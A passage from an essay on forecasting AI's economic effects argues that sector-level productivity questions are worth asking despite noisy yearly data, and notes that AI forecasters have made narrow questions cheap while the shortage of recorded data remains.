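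### Are sector questions worth the trouble?

Sector data are noisy from year to year. Productivity growth at American software publishers roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, so the accuracy of a forecast for either year would have depended mostly on luck. Averaging over several years makes a faster trend much easier to recognise. Suppose growth varies around its trend by a standard deviation of 5 percentage points a year, independently each year. Halving the hours needed per unit of output in five years requires productivity growth of 14.9% a year. That is about one standard deviation above the publishers' usual 9.7% in a single year, but about 2.3 standard deviations above it over a five-year average. A warning that takes five years to confirm comes too late, and counting hours directly at a fixed group of firms would probably reduce the noise sooner.

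A stronger objection is that general ability matters more. If there is an even chance of general AI before 2028, a five-year forecast for accounting is a poor use of time. Forecasters with that view have good reason to concentrate on AI research, where a change could affect everything else. But AI research is itself a sector, and these forecasters changed their minds in 2026 because of labour uplift and the pace of progress inside it. Anyone who expects general AI in the 2040s, as many of the panel's experts do, has even more reason to ask about sectors, because years of smaller changes would come first. Forethought argues that those changes could also affect how well people handle the later ones.

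Cost used to be a practical reason to ask only a few broad questions. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, while prediction markets cover only a few topics of general interest. AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, so narrow questions have become cheap to ask. It isn't yet clear how well AI forecasters handle less standard questions, such as how a change in one thing would affect another. The forecasting company Good Judgment argues for using superforecasters and AI together in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026).

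But cheaper forecasts don't solve the shortage of data. An AI could predict hours per accepted manual for every publisher in the country, but nobody could score the predictions unless the publishers recorded those hours.
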